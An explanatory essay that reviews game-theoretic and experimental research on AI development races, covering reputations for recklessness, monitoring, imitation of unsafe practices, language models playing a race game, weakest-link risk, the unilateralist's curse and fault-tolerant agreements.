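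### Does it pay to look crazy?

In the chain-store game, an ordinary chain gains by imitating a crazy one that always fights new competitors, because their best response to such a chain is to stay out. Political leaders who cultivate a reputation for madness follow the same logic.

In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a reputation for never stopping encourages the rival to race, because racing against an opponent who never stops gives a payoff of 1.18, while stopping gives 0.74. A racer benefits instead from a reputation for stopping as soon as the rival does.

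Imitation could again help a lab if a rival's best response to a reckless lab were to give way, for example because two racers created much more danger than one. In this model they don't, because the hazard depends only on the leader. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a case in which each side doubts the other's motives and has a reputation to protect. Both keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give in. Two labs that both tried to look unstoppable would probably do the same.

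### What does a 5% threshold mean?

If firms can see instantly when a rival stops, the trust a firm needs in order to stop first drops to a 4.7% chance that its rival is rational. This figure is also calculated from the paper's formulas. It is so low because racing ends in certain disaster, while a successful joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

The threshold marks when stopping is a good bet for one firm, which can be the case even when stopping is unlikely to prevent disaster. Disaster is certain if either firm is a never-stopping type. When each firm is rational with probability 4.7%, both are rational only about 0.2% of the time. Even at 90%, there is a 19% chance that at least one never stops. Getting this chance below 10% would require each firm to be rational with a probability of about 95%.

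Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers in *Racing to Ruin* also violate their own requirement that r be greater than α − β, since r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume after a pause, they explain that this condition keeps payoffs finite even if both firms race forever without a disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, payoffs stay finite anyway because the hazard is greater than α, so the 4.7% is still a valid result of the formulas. But the thresholds change a lot when the parameters meet the condition.

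| r | λ | Detection rate ω | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | instant | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 19.3% | 46.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 73.7% | 58.4% |

All four rows are calculated with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the last two meet the condition. The third row differs from the second only in its discount rate, yet stopping first requires 47% trust instead of 17%. In the last row, the hazard is also lower, so racing is less dangerous, and stopping first requires 58% trust even though detection is twice as fast.

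If a race would end in disaster after ten years on average, the discount rates in the first two rows correspond to a firm discounting future profits at 1% a year, and the rate in the last row to 5%. A company under pressure from investors may well be closer to 5%. Its managers would then stop first only if they thought their rival was more likely than not to be rational.

The last row also reverses the usual order, because stopping together now takes more trust than stopping first, and there is no medium zone. Below 58% trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 58% and 74%, the firms can't rely on a shared stopping date, since each would do better by waiting to see whether the other had stopped. They can still end the race if one stops first and the other follows.

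### Better monitoring can break a pause before it repairs one

In this model, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped makes it easier for a firm to stop first, but makes an agreement to stop on a shared date harder to keep. A firm that stops first benefits from fast detection because a rational rival will follow sooner. A firm that breaks the agreement also benefits, because it finds out sooner whether its rival has stopped and therefore spends less time in danger.

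Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, or an 8.3% probability that each firm is rational. With their original parameters, the thresholds at three detection rates are as follows.

| Detection rate ω | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% | rational firms stop together, or both race forever |
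| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | both race forever |
| 2 | 18.5% | 7.9% | one rational firm stops first and the other follows |

A shared stopping date works only up to an ω of about 0.43, and stopping first benefits a firm only once ω exceeds about 1.79. Between these rates, neither approach produces a pause, so better monitoring can end cooperation before making it possible again. Above the higher rate, cooperation takes a different form, in which one firm stops first and the other follows.

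With these parameters, the gap exists only when trust is between about 7% and 12% and the detection delay is roughly as long as the expected time to disaster. If a race would lead to disaster after ten years on average, the harmful delays at 8.3% trust run from about 5.6 to 23 years. If inspectors reported a stop within six months, the delay would be well below that range, and the trust needed to stop first would be about 5%. If disaster were only one year away on average, the harmful delays would run from about seven months to 2.3 years. Delays of that length are easier to imagine for secret research inside a lab.

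The result is a weak argument against monitoring, but it does affect how to use it. Where firms trust each other very little, a slight improvement in monitoring may do harm even though a large one would help. If detection is fast, a plan in which one side stops first and the other promises to follow is more robust than a plan for everyone to stop at the same time.

### Which assumptions matter most?

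The danger in Fudenberg and Koh's main model comes from developing the technology, and it vanishes once both firms stop. They also consider a risk that persists at the level the firms have reached, as it might if a finished AI system were itself dangerous. A firm whose rival has stopped then has to ask how much extra danger further progress would add. It stops only if

α ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises. In the trust examples, the hazard is high but constant, so λ′ is zero and no firm would ever stop, however much it trusted its rival. The low thresholds therefore apply only if a pause really does remove most of the danger. If the hazard does rise as the technology advances, adding the same extra danger at every level prolongs the race, because firms then have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

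Both firms also know the true hazard. Suppose instead that the hazard is 1 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm's profit grows at rate 0.5, above the hazard it perceives, so it will keep going even after its rival has stopped. It behaves exactly like a never-stopping type, but it is a misinformed violator, and convincing evidence about the danger would stop it.

The number of racers also matters. The guaranteed stop under perfect observation holds for any number of rational firms, but the analysis of trust covers only two. If five labs each had an independent 90% chance of being rational, the chance that none was a never-stopping type would be only 59%.

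Treating the labs' types as independent is a strong assumption, since labs in the same industry share investors, staff and beliefs. If types are correlated, a rational lab can treat its own rationality as some evidence that its rivals are rational too, which makes stopping more attractive. Correlation also means that a culture that produces one never-stopping lab may produce several.

Assuming that stops are permanent is a further simplification. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume, the threat of renewed racing might lead them to stop earlier, but similar threats could also prolong a race. Real pauses are closer to the case where firms can resume, since a lab that stops training a model usually keeps its chips and staff.

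Nobody in the model can force a never-stopping firm to stop. Suppose an outside authority would force it to stop after the other firm had stopped, taking as long on average as a rational rival would take to notice that the other firm had stopped. With the original parameters and a detection rate of 0.5, stopping first would then be worth 3.24 against either type of rival, compared with 1.18 for racing, so a rational firm would stop without needing to trust its rival. The chance of a disaster before the authority acted would still be two in three, so the authority would need to act faster than that.

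## What happens when racers copy and react instead of calculating?

In the models so far, racers calculate which choice is best for them, and even a type that never stops matters mainly because rational rivals calculate how to respond to it. Real companies may simply copy or react to each other. A lab may drop a safety practice because a more successful rival managed without it, or cut a corner because a competitor just did. Neither requires an unusual taste for risk or a careful estimate of the penalty.

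### How strategies spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of behaviour. Biologists developed it to explain how inherited traits spread, but it also works for habits that companies copy from each other. Each player follows a fixed strategy, such as always taking precautions. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of another player, chosen at random, and copies that player's strategy with probability

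1 / (1 + exp(−β(other's payoff − own payoff)))

Here β is the strength of selection, meaning how much success influences copying. If β is 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the players earn. If the other player earns 50 more, the chance is 62% when β is 0.01 and over 99% when β is 0.1. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random, which is called mutation. Weak selection and frequent mutation represent limited rationality, as in players who misjudge what works or try things out.

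When mutation is rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. When two strategies compete in a large population, the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either usually prevails.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to pairs of labs competing for supremacy in some field of AI. A lab that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and, in their main example, works 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Each lab follows one of three strategies. Always Safe takes precautions in every round, Always Unsafe never does, and Conditionally Safe starts with precautions and then copies its rival's previous move.

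Which strategy spreads depends on how long the race takes to win. Suppose supremacy takes 100 rounds of careful work and is worth 10,000, so that income along the way hardly matters. Two safe labs share the prize and earn 50 each per round. Ignoring setbacks, an unsafe lab facing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, or 150 per round, while two unsafe labs earn 75 each per round. A safe lab facing an unsafe one earns almost nothing.

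| Chance of a setback | Safe lab facing a safe lab | Unsafe lab facing a safe lab | Unsafe lab facing an unsafe lab | Strategy that spreads | Strategy that pays more if both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | unsafe | safe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | safe | safe |

When the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the labs would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway, so regulation can help them. Above 78%, imitation favours safety without regulation. Below 33%, regulation backfires, because it slows down labs that would all earn more by taking the risk. With five labs in each race instead of two, the upper limit of the middle range rises from 78% to 94%, since a single unsafe lab is enough to beat all the safe ones.

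Conditionally Safe makes little difference in a short race, because it loses the lead by playing safe in the first round. It does much better in a very long race, where each round's income matters far more than the final prize. If nobody detects unsafe work, the paper's formulas imply that Always Safe prevails over Always Unsafe only when the risk is above 64%, while Conditionally Safe does so above 25%, because it gives up only one round's advantage to an unsafe rival. But two unsafe labs still earn more than two safe ones until the risk reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50%, the labs may therefore be more careful than is good for their income, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range.

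These warnings against regulation are weaker than they sound, because the model measures social welfare by the labs' own average payoff and leaves out any harm to users or the public. It also measures that payoff per round, which favors labs that finish quickly. At a 20% risk, two unsafe labs can expect to win 8,000 between them, compared with 10,000 for two safe labs. The unsafe pair earns more per round only because it finishes in two thirds of the time, which helps if another race follows. In a single race for superintelligence, the safe pair would win more at any level of risk, so there would be no low-risk zone where regulation does harm unless arriving early had some value of its own.

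### Punishing only those who promised

A regulator may not know how risky a technology is until labs have built it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models a race in which labs are punished only for breaking a safety promise. Two labs can agree before the race to take safety precautions. If one agrees and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A lab that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, but labs that wanted an agreement will also skip precautions when racing against it.

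One strategy in this model exactly fits the definition of a norm-violating actor. It promises safety to exploit careful partners, then never takes precautions. Another strategy keeps its promises but leaves the burden of punishing violators to others. Even with both strategies present, the agreements produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, and they left labs free to take risks where the danger was low.

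This depends on partners or institutions noticing a breach and being able to slow the violator down. The White House Accord includes the promise but no penalty for breaking it. A lab that signed it and skipped its audits would keep both its speed and whatever trust it had gained by signing.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that rewarding safe labs avoids the over-regulation that punishment can cause.

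Whom the labs copy also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed players in networks where a few had many more connections than the rest. They then made some of the best-connected players always choose safety, regardless of their payoffs. In a long race, one such player in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe. Presumably a well-connected lab that never took precautions could spread the opposite habit. But only a handful of companies lead the AI race, so results from a network of a thousand may not carry over.

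### Do labs evolve?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper on sharing technology to prevent races, objects that the evolutionary framework leaves out strategic choice and assumes instead that a process like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Stafford and Trager add that in their own model, deployment always carries some risk and failures also harm other players.

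Selection in these models means that labs choose by comparing results instead of predicting their rivals' moves, not that unsafe labs go out of business. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that varying the strength of selection covers the ways of updating that researchers have measured in people. In the supplement to *To regulate or not*, an unsafe lab's disaster can also destroy a safe rival's income, and the limits of the dilemma zone in a short race stay the same. This offers limited reassurance because a safe lab that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose, and the model contains no outcome worse than earning nothing.

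Models in which racers only copy past success still leave out strategic reasoning that can matter. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. The leader keeps its side of the bargain because the laggard could resume racing. Players who only imitate can't reason about that threat. They also need a record of successes and failures to learn from, and a race that ended in a global catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. Imitation is therefore a more plausible account of routine practices, such as how long to test each new model, than of a final race to superintelligence.

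The models may exaggerate the pressure even in ordinary competition. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the models focus on winner-takes-all races, while real developers can also cooperate, for example on shared safety benchmarks.

### An AI race with human players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a technology company and chose Safe (one step forward) or Unsafe (one and a half steps) in each round, seeing the rival's choice only afterwards. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine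 rounds.

In each round, the two players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

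Suppose first that a player must choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. If the maximum risk is p, the expected payoffs over nine rounds are:

- Safe against Safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- Unsafe against Safe: (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p)
- Unsafe against Unsafe: (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p)
- Safe against Unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

Against a safe rival, Unsafe yields a higher payoff than Safe if 121.6(1 − p) > 59, which holds when the risk p is below about 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, it does so if 68(1 − p) > 5.4, which holds when p is below about 92.1%. Below 51.5%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, so mutual Unsafe is the only Nash equilibrium. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 92.1%, mutual Safe is the only equilibrium.

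| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | both safe, or both unsafe |

Mutual safety is more fragile if players can change their behaviour during the race. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe for the rest, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player's expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Always Safe is therefore never an equilibrium once such strategies are available.

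Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium strategy among the four that Domingos and Han compared at a maximum risk of 90%. Against an unsafe rival, it plays Safe once and then Unsafe, which leaves it half a step behind for the rest of the race. It loses the prize but never faces a setback, so it earns 16.6 in a nine-round race, while two players who always choose Unsafe average 6.8 each. Losing is the better outcome only because the loser can't have a setback in the model, whereas a lab that lost a real race could still suffer from the winner's disaster.

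### What the participants did

Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how often they did so.

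The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results, and the figure for that group was 64%. The difference may not be a response to risk, because this group took part later than the others and had a different makeup. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

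The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were 2.3 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it 70% of the time. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

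The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

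Even the effect of the rival's last move depends on the method. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The finding that people react to their rivals is plausible and fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoners' dilemma, but it needs a new study designed to test it.

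Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. With strong selection, the model predicts unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, but they observed 64%, 56% and 56%. The best fit has a selection strength (β) of 0.01, which gives a player only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 more. This suggests people's choices were noisy and is only weak evidence that they were imitating success.

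### From participants to companies

Nobody in the experiment broke a rule, since Unsafe was a permitted choice. Participants could lose only a few pounds, and they had no board, regulator or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful when others would suffer too. It also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival.

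The experiment can make it more credible that labs abandon safety practices in response to their rivals. If ordinary people cut corners after a rival does, whatever their attitude to risk, a lab that abandons a safety practice needn't have unusual aims either. It might return to the practice if its rival did. Outsiders could test this by checking whether labs' violations follow those of their competitors and stop when the competitors stop. Such evidence would be more useful than a larger experiment with the same £2 prize.

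Han worked on the evolutionary models, this experiment and the follow-up below, so they support each other less than independent studies would.

### AI models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The models were two small GPT-5 models from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself.

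The researchers also tested whether a model can follow the game. Their main audit used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but the audit doesn't establish that the seven understood the race.

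The models' behaviour varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time. The models also responded differently to risk. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at all three risk levels.

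GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it seems to choose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The human players also differed more from one another. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Humans appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Overall, 13% of the sequences, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of the patterns.

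Small changes in presentation could alter the results too. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and put the game into different stories. Some stories changed how often the model chose the unsafe option when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the rules were identical. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices are weak evidence about strategy.

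Simulated players are cheap, and they may help researchers find confusing instructions before paying human participants. They are weak evidence about real labs, because the person who writes the prompt can largely determine the result. The researchers added a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing that sentence from the most cautious version to the boldest raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play by 98 percentage points.

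## How much harm can one violator do?

A lab that cuts corners may lead its rivals to do the same, but it can also cause a disaster by itself. How much it adds to the total danger depends on whether any lab could cause a disaster or only the one with the most advanced system could.

### When any lab can cause the disaster

Suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The probability that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the total risk is 4.9%. This is a weakest-link risk, because everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful lab. If one lab drops its precautions and its own risk rises to 20%, the total rises to 23.2%.

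| Risk at the fifth lab | Risk at each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 1% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 34.8% |

In the third row, the four careful labs have cut their risk by 90%, but the total risk falls by less than three percentage points. Even if all four closed, the total risk would still be 20%. Cutting the violator's risk from 20% to 16.7% would lower the total as much as closing the four careful labs.

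The exact totals depend on the labs' failures being independent. Labs that relied on the same flawed safety method might fail in the same circumstances, which would make the total lower. But with one lab at 20% and four at 1%, the total must be between 20% and 24%, however their failures are related.

A careful lab may therefore do more good by sharing its safety methods with the violator than by making its own work safer. This helps only if the violator uses the methods, but even a lab that would never stop racing might accept precautions that didn't slow it down.

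In the last row, the other labs react to the violator. In Polborn's model, careful players loosen their restrictions to match the most reckless one. Here, the total risk reaches 34.8% even if the other four labs each let their own risk rise only to 5%.

### When only the leader is dangerous

In other models, such as that of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions affect the total risk. If a careful lab with a risk of 1% is sure to win, the total risk is 1%, even if a violator with a risk of 20% is behind it. If the violator has a 10% chance of overtaking, the total is 2.9%, and if it is sure to overtake, the total is 20%. In these models, the careful lab's lead itself reduces the total risk for as long as it lasts.

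The gap between closed and open-weight models gives some idea of how long that might be. Companies run closed models on their own servers, while anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two kinds' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

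Three months is at the short end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

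These figures measure how soon a violator could use a capability. Building the next one is harder. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and far more chips, plus skilled staff, to improve on it. But a violator doesn't have to wait for an open release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding a model's weights, also lists leaks, theft and independent development as ways for others to catch up.

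A lead offers lasting protection only if the danger always comes from the newest systems. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous, a laggard will reach it a few months after the leader does, however far ahead the leader is by then. This already seems to apply to some cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

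The gap can also be much smaller for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested practical knowledge relevant to biological threats in August 2025, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model.

Releasing a model's weights breaks a norm only if others expected the developer to withhold them. According to the paper, a release is irreversible because users can copy and modify the model outside the developer's control. The threat of a penalty can deter a calculating violator, but imposing the penalty can't undo the release.

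### Well-meaning actors who act alone

An actor can do this kind of harm with good intentions and ordinary judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If they act independently, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but his release alone was enough to start a plague.

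Suppose that releasing a certain AI model has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each lab's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The probability p that a lab mistakenly considers the release beneficial is 16%. The probability that at least one of N labs does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This comes to 50% for four labs and 58% for five. The formula is the same as for the five independent disasters, but here the labs' errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The bias arises because one optimistic lab is enough for a release, however many of the others are pessimistic.

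If all five labs accepted a majority vote, they would release the model only 3% of the time. If they couldn't communicate, they could still reduce the danger by requiring stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for cases where the values of such actions vary around zero as widely as the labs' errors in estimating them. With four labs, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. In the example, this would cut the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%.

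One violator can undo much of the vote's benefit. If four labs respect the vote but the fifth follows its own judgement, the chance of a release rises from 3% to 17%. That is still far below 58%, so the vote is worth holding even without the fifth lab's cooperation. But if the fifth lab is determined to release the model whatever anyone thinks, the vote achieves nothing. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one of five nations wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead regardless of the result. They suggest that excluding that nation from the vote may be fairer and encourage others to accept the result, but this wouldn't stop the project.

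A lab that breaks a norm because it is too optimistic is a misinformed violator, so it might change its mind after hearing the other labs' reasons. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Labs read much of the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they make a vote among the labs less reliable, because the majority may share the same mistake.

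The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a step. If a pause has a true value of +1 but needs the approval of all five labs, at least one lab will mistakenly reject it 58% of the time. An agreement that takes effect only when everyone joins is therefore vulnerable to a single pessimist as well as to a violator.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is a good reason not to silence whistleblowers in AI labs, but it is a weaker argument for releasing a dangerous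 model, because a mistake could be irreversible and affect everyone.

### Does the number of labs matter?

More firms mean more chances for one of them to make a mistake. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the number of firms also changes how each one behaves. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does, even though no firm has broken a rule.

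Restricting the firms' resources doesn't always help. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed. One of the economists, Wioletta Dziuda, suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the model, credible promises to go slowly also help, because rivals respond by slowing down too.

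Such a promise wouldn't influence a type that never stops. Whether having fewer labs would still help depends on how the risks add up. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of being a violator, and a violator has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, while any other lab has a 1% risk. The average risk per lab is then 2.9%. If any lab can cause the catastrophe, the total risk is 13.7% with five labs and 5.7% with two.

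If only the winner can cause the harm, and every lab is equally likely to win, the total risk is 2.9% with either number of labs, because two labs are less likely to include a violator, but a violator among them is more likely to win. In reality, a violator that saves time by cutting corners would win more than its share of races, which again favors having fewer labs.

### Can an agreement tolerate faulty players?

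Computer scientists design networks that keep working when some machines break down or send false information. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) applied this idea to economics. A planner wants to choose an outcome that suits the players' preferences but doesn't know them, so the planner sets rules that turn the players' messages into an outcome. Some players may be faulty, which means that they don't act on those preferences. They may be making mistakes, trying to sabotage the process or pursuing unknown aims. Nobody knows which players are faulty, only the maximum number there could be.

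The rules must make following the plan the best choice for each non-faulty player, whatever the faulty players do, as long as the other non-faulty players follow it too. They must also keep the faulty players' actions from leading to an unacceptable outcome.

In one of Eliaz's examples, the planner wants to give a prize to the person who values it most. The players know who that is, and those who can't have the prize themselves want that person to get it. With five players, of whom at most one is faulty, the main rules are:

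- If at least four players name the same person, that person gets the prize.
- If exactly three agree, their choice still stands, unless the other two both name the same person outside their pair.

A single faulty player can't overturn a choice the other four agree on. Two players can challenge a false consensus, and at least one of them must be sound. They can't use the challenge to take the prize for themselves.

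Eliaz proves that such rules exist for a wide class of decisions if there are at least three players and the number of faulty ones is below n/2 − 1, where n is the total number of players. Five players can therefore tolerate one faulty player, and seven can tolerate two. Three or four players can't tolerate any under this result, and it doesn't cover a race between two states. The decision also can't give any single player a veto, so if all but one of the players prefer the same outcome to every other, that outcome must be acceptable. The limit on faulty players has to be common knowledge, and rules designed for a limit of two may fail when the limit is one.

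The main obstacle to applying Eliaz's method to an AI race is that it requires a planner who controls the outcome. A lab with its own chips can ignore the planner's decision and train its model anyway. The method would better suit an institution that runs a shared computing centre and has to decide which projects to allow, based on reports from labs that might be lying.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies how players can manage without a trusted mediator, for example when each holds part of a secret that they want to reconstruct. It defines two kinds of protection. A plan is k-resilient if no member of a group of up to k players can gain when the group abandons it together. It is t-immune if up to t players can behave in any way without making those who follow the plan worse off. A (k, t)-robust plan combines the two, so a group of k players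 can't gain by deviating, whatever t others do. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is only guaranteed to be 1-resilient.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, a review by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), describes a bargaining game in which each player gets 2 if everyone stays to bargain. If anyone goes home, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, because staying gives everyone the highest possible payoff, but one irrational player who goes home leaves everyone who stays with nothing.

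If any lab can cause a catastrophe, one lab that violates a pause in AI development raises the risk for everyone, so the pause isn't immune to even one faulty player. No voting rule can change that while the violator has the means to cause a catastrophe. If only the leading lab is dangerous, a pause can be immune to a violator that is far behind, but only until the violator catches up.

Robustness can also be impossible when communication is expensive. Suppose a plan requires one player to send another a message, and the recipient might be a faulty player who never responds to anyone. The sender would then do better not to send it, so the plan isn't robust, however many players there are. Inspections under an AI agreement would cost far more than messages. The review suggests weaker goals, such as planning for the worst case or protecting only against the kinds of irrational behaviour that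 are likely to occur.

No published work seems to apply either approach to agreements between AI labs or states. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which AI agents try to settle on a common value while malicious agents secretly try to prevent it. Those agents can disrupt the discussion, but a lab that breaks a pause can also keep building the technology the agreement was meant to stop.

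## How do scenarios and war games treat an actor who breaks the rules?

Eliaz's rules work whatever the faulty players do, but anyone planning for a real race has to consider what such players would try. The usual tools for this are scenarios and war games. A scenario is a written account of one possible course of events. In a war game, people or AI models take the roles and choose the moves.

Scenarios and war games can include behavior that is hard to put into an equation. A government can split into hawks and doves, mistake an accident for an attack, panic, or steal what it can't build. In a war game, a player can also think of a move that the designers missed.

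Neither scenarios nor war games give probabilities. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has an 11% chance of coming true, however convincing each step is. Counting results over several runs of a war game gives only a rough estimate. If nobody breaks an agreement in six runs, the chance of a breach in each run could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to similar players in the same game.

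### A theft and a narrow reading

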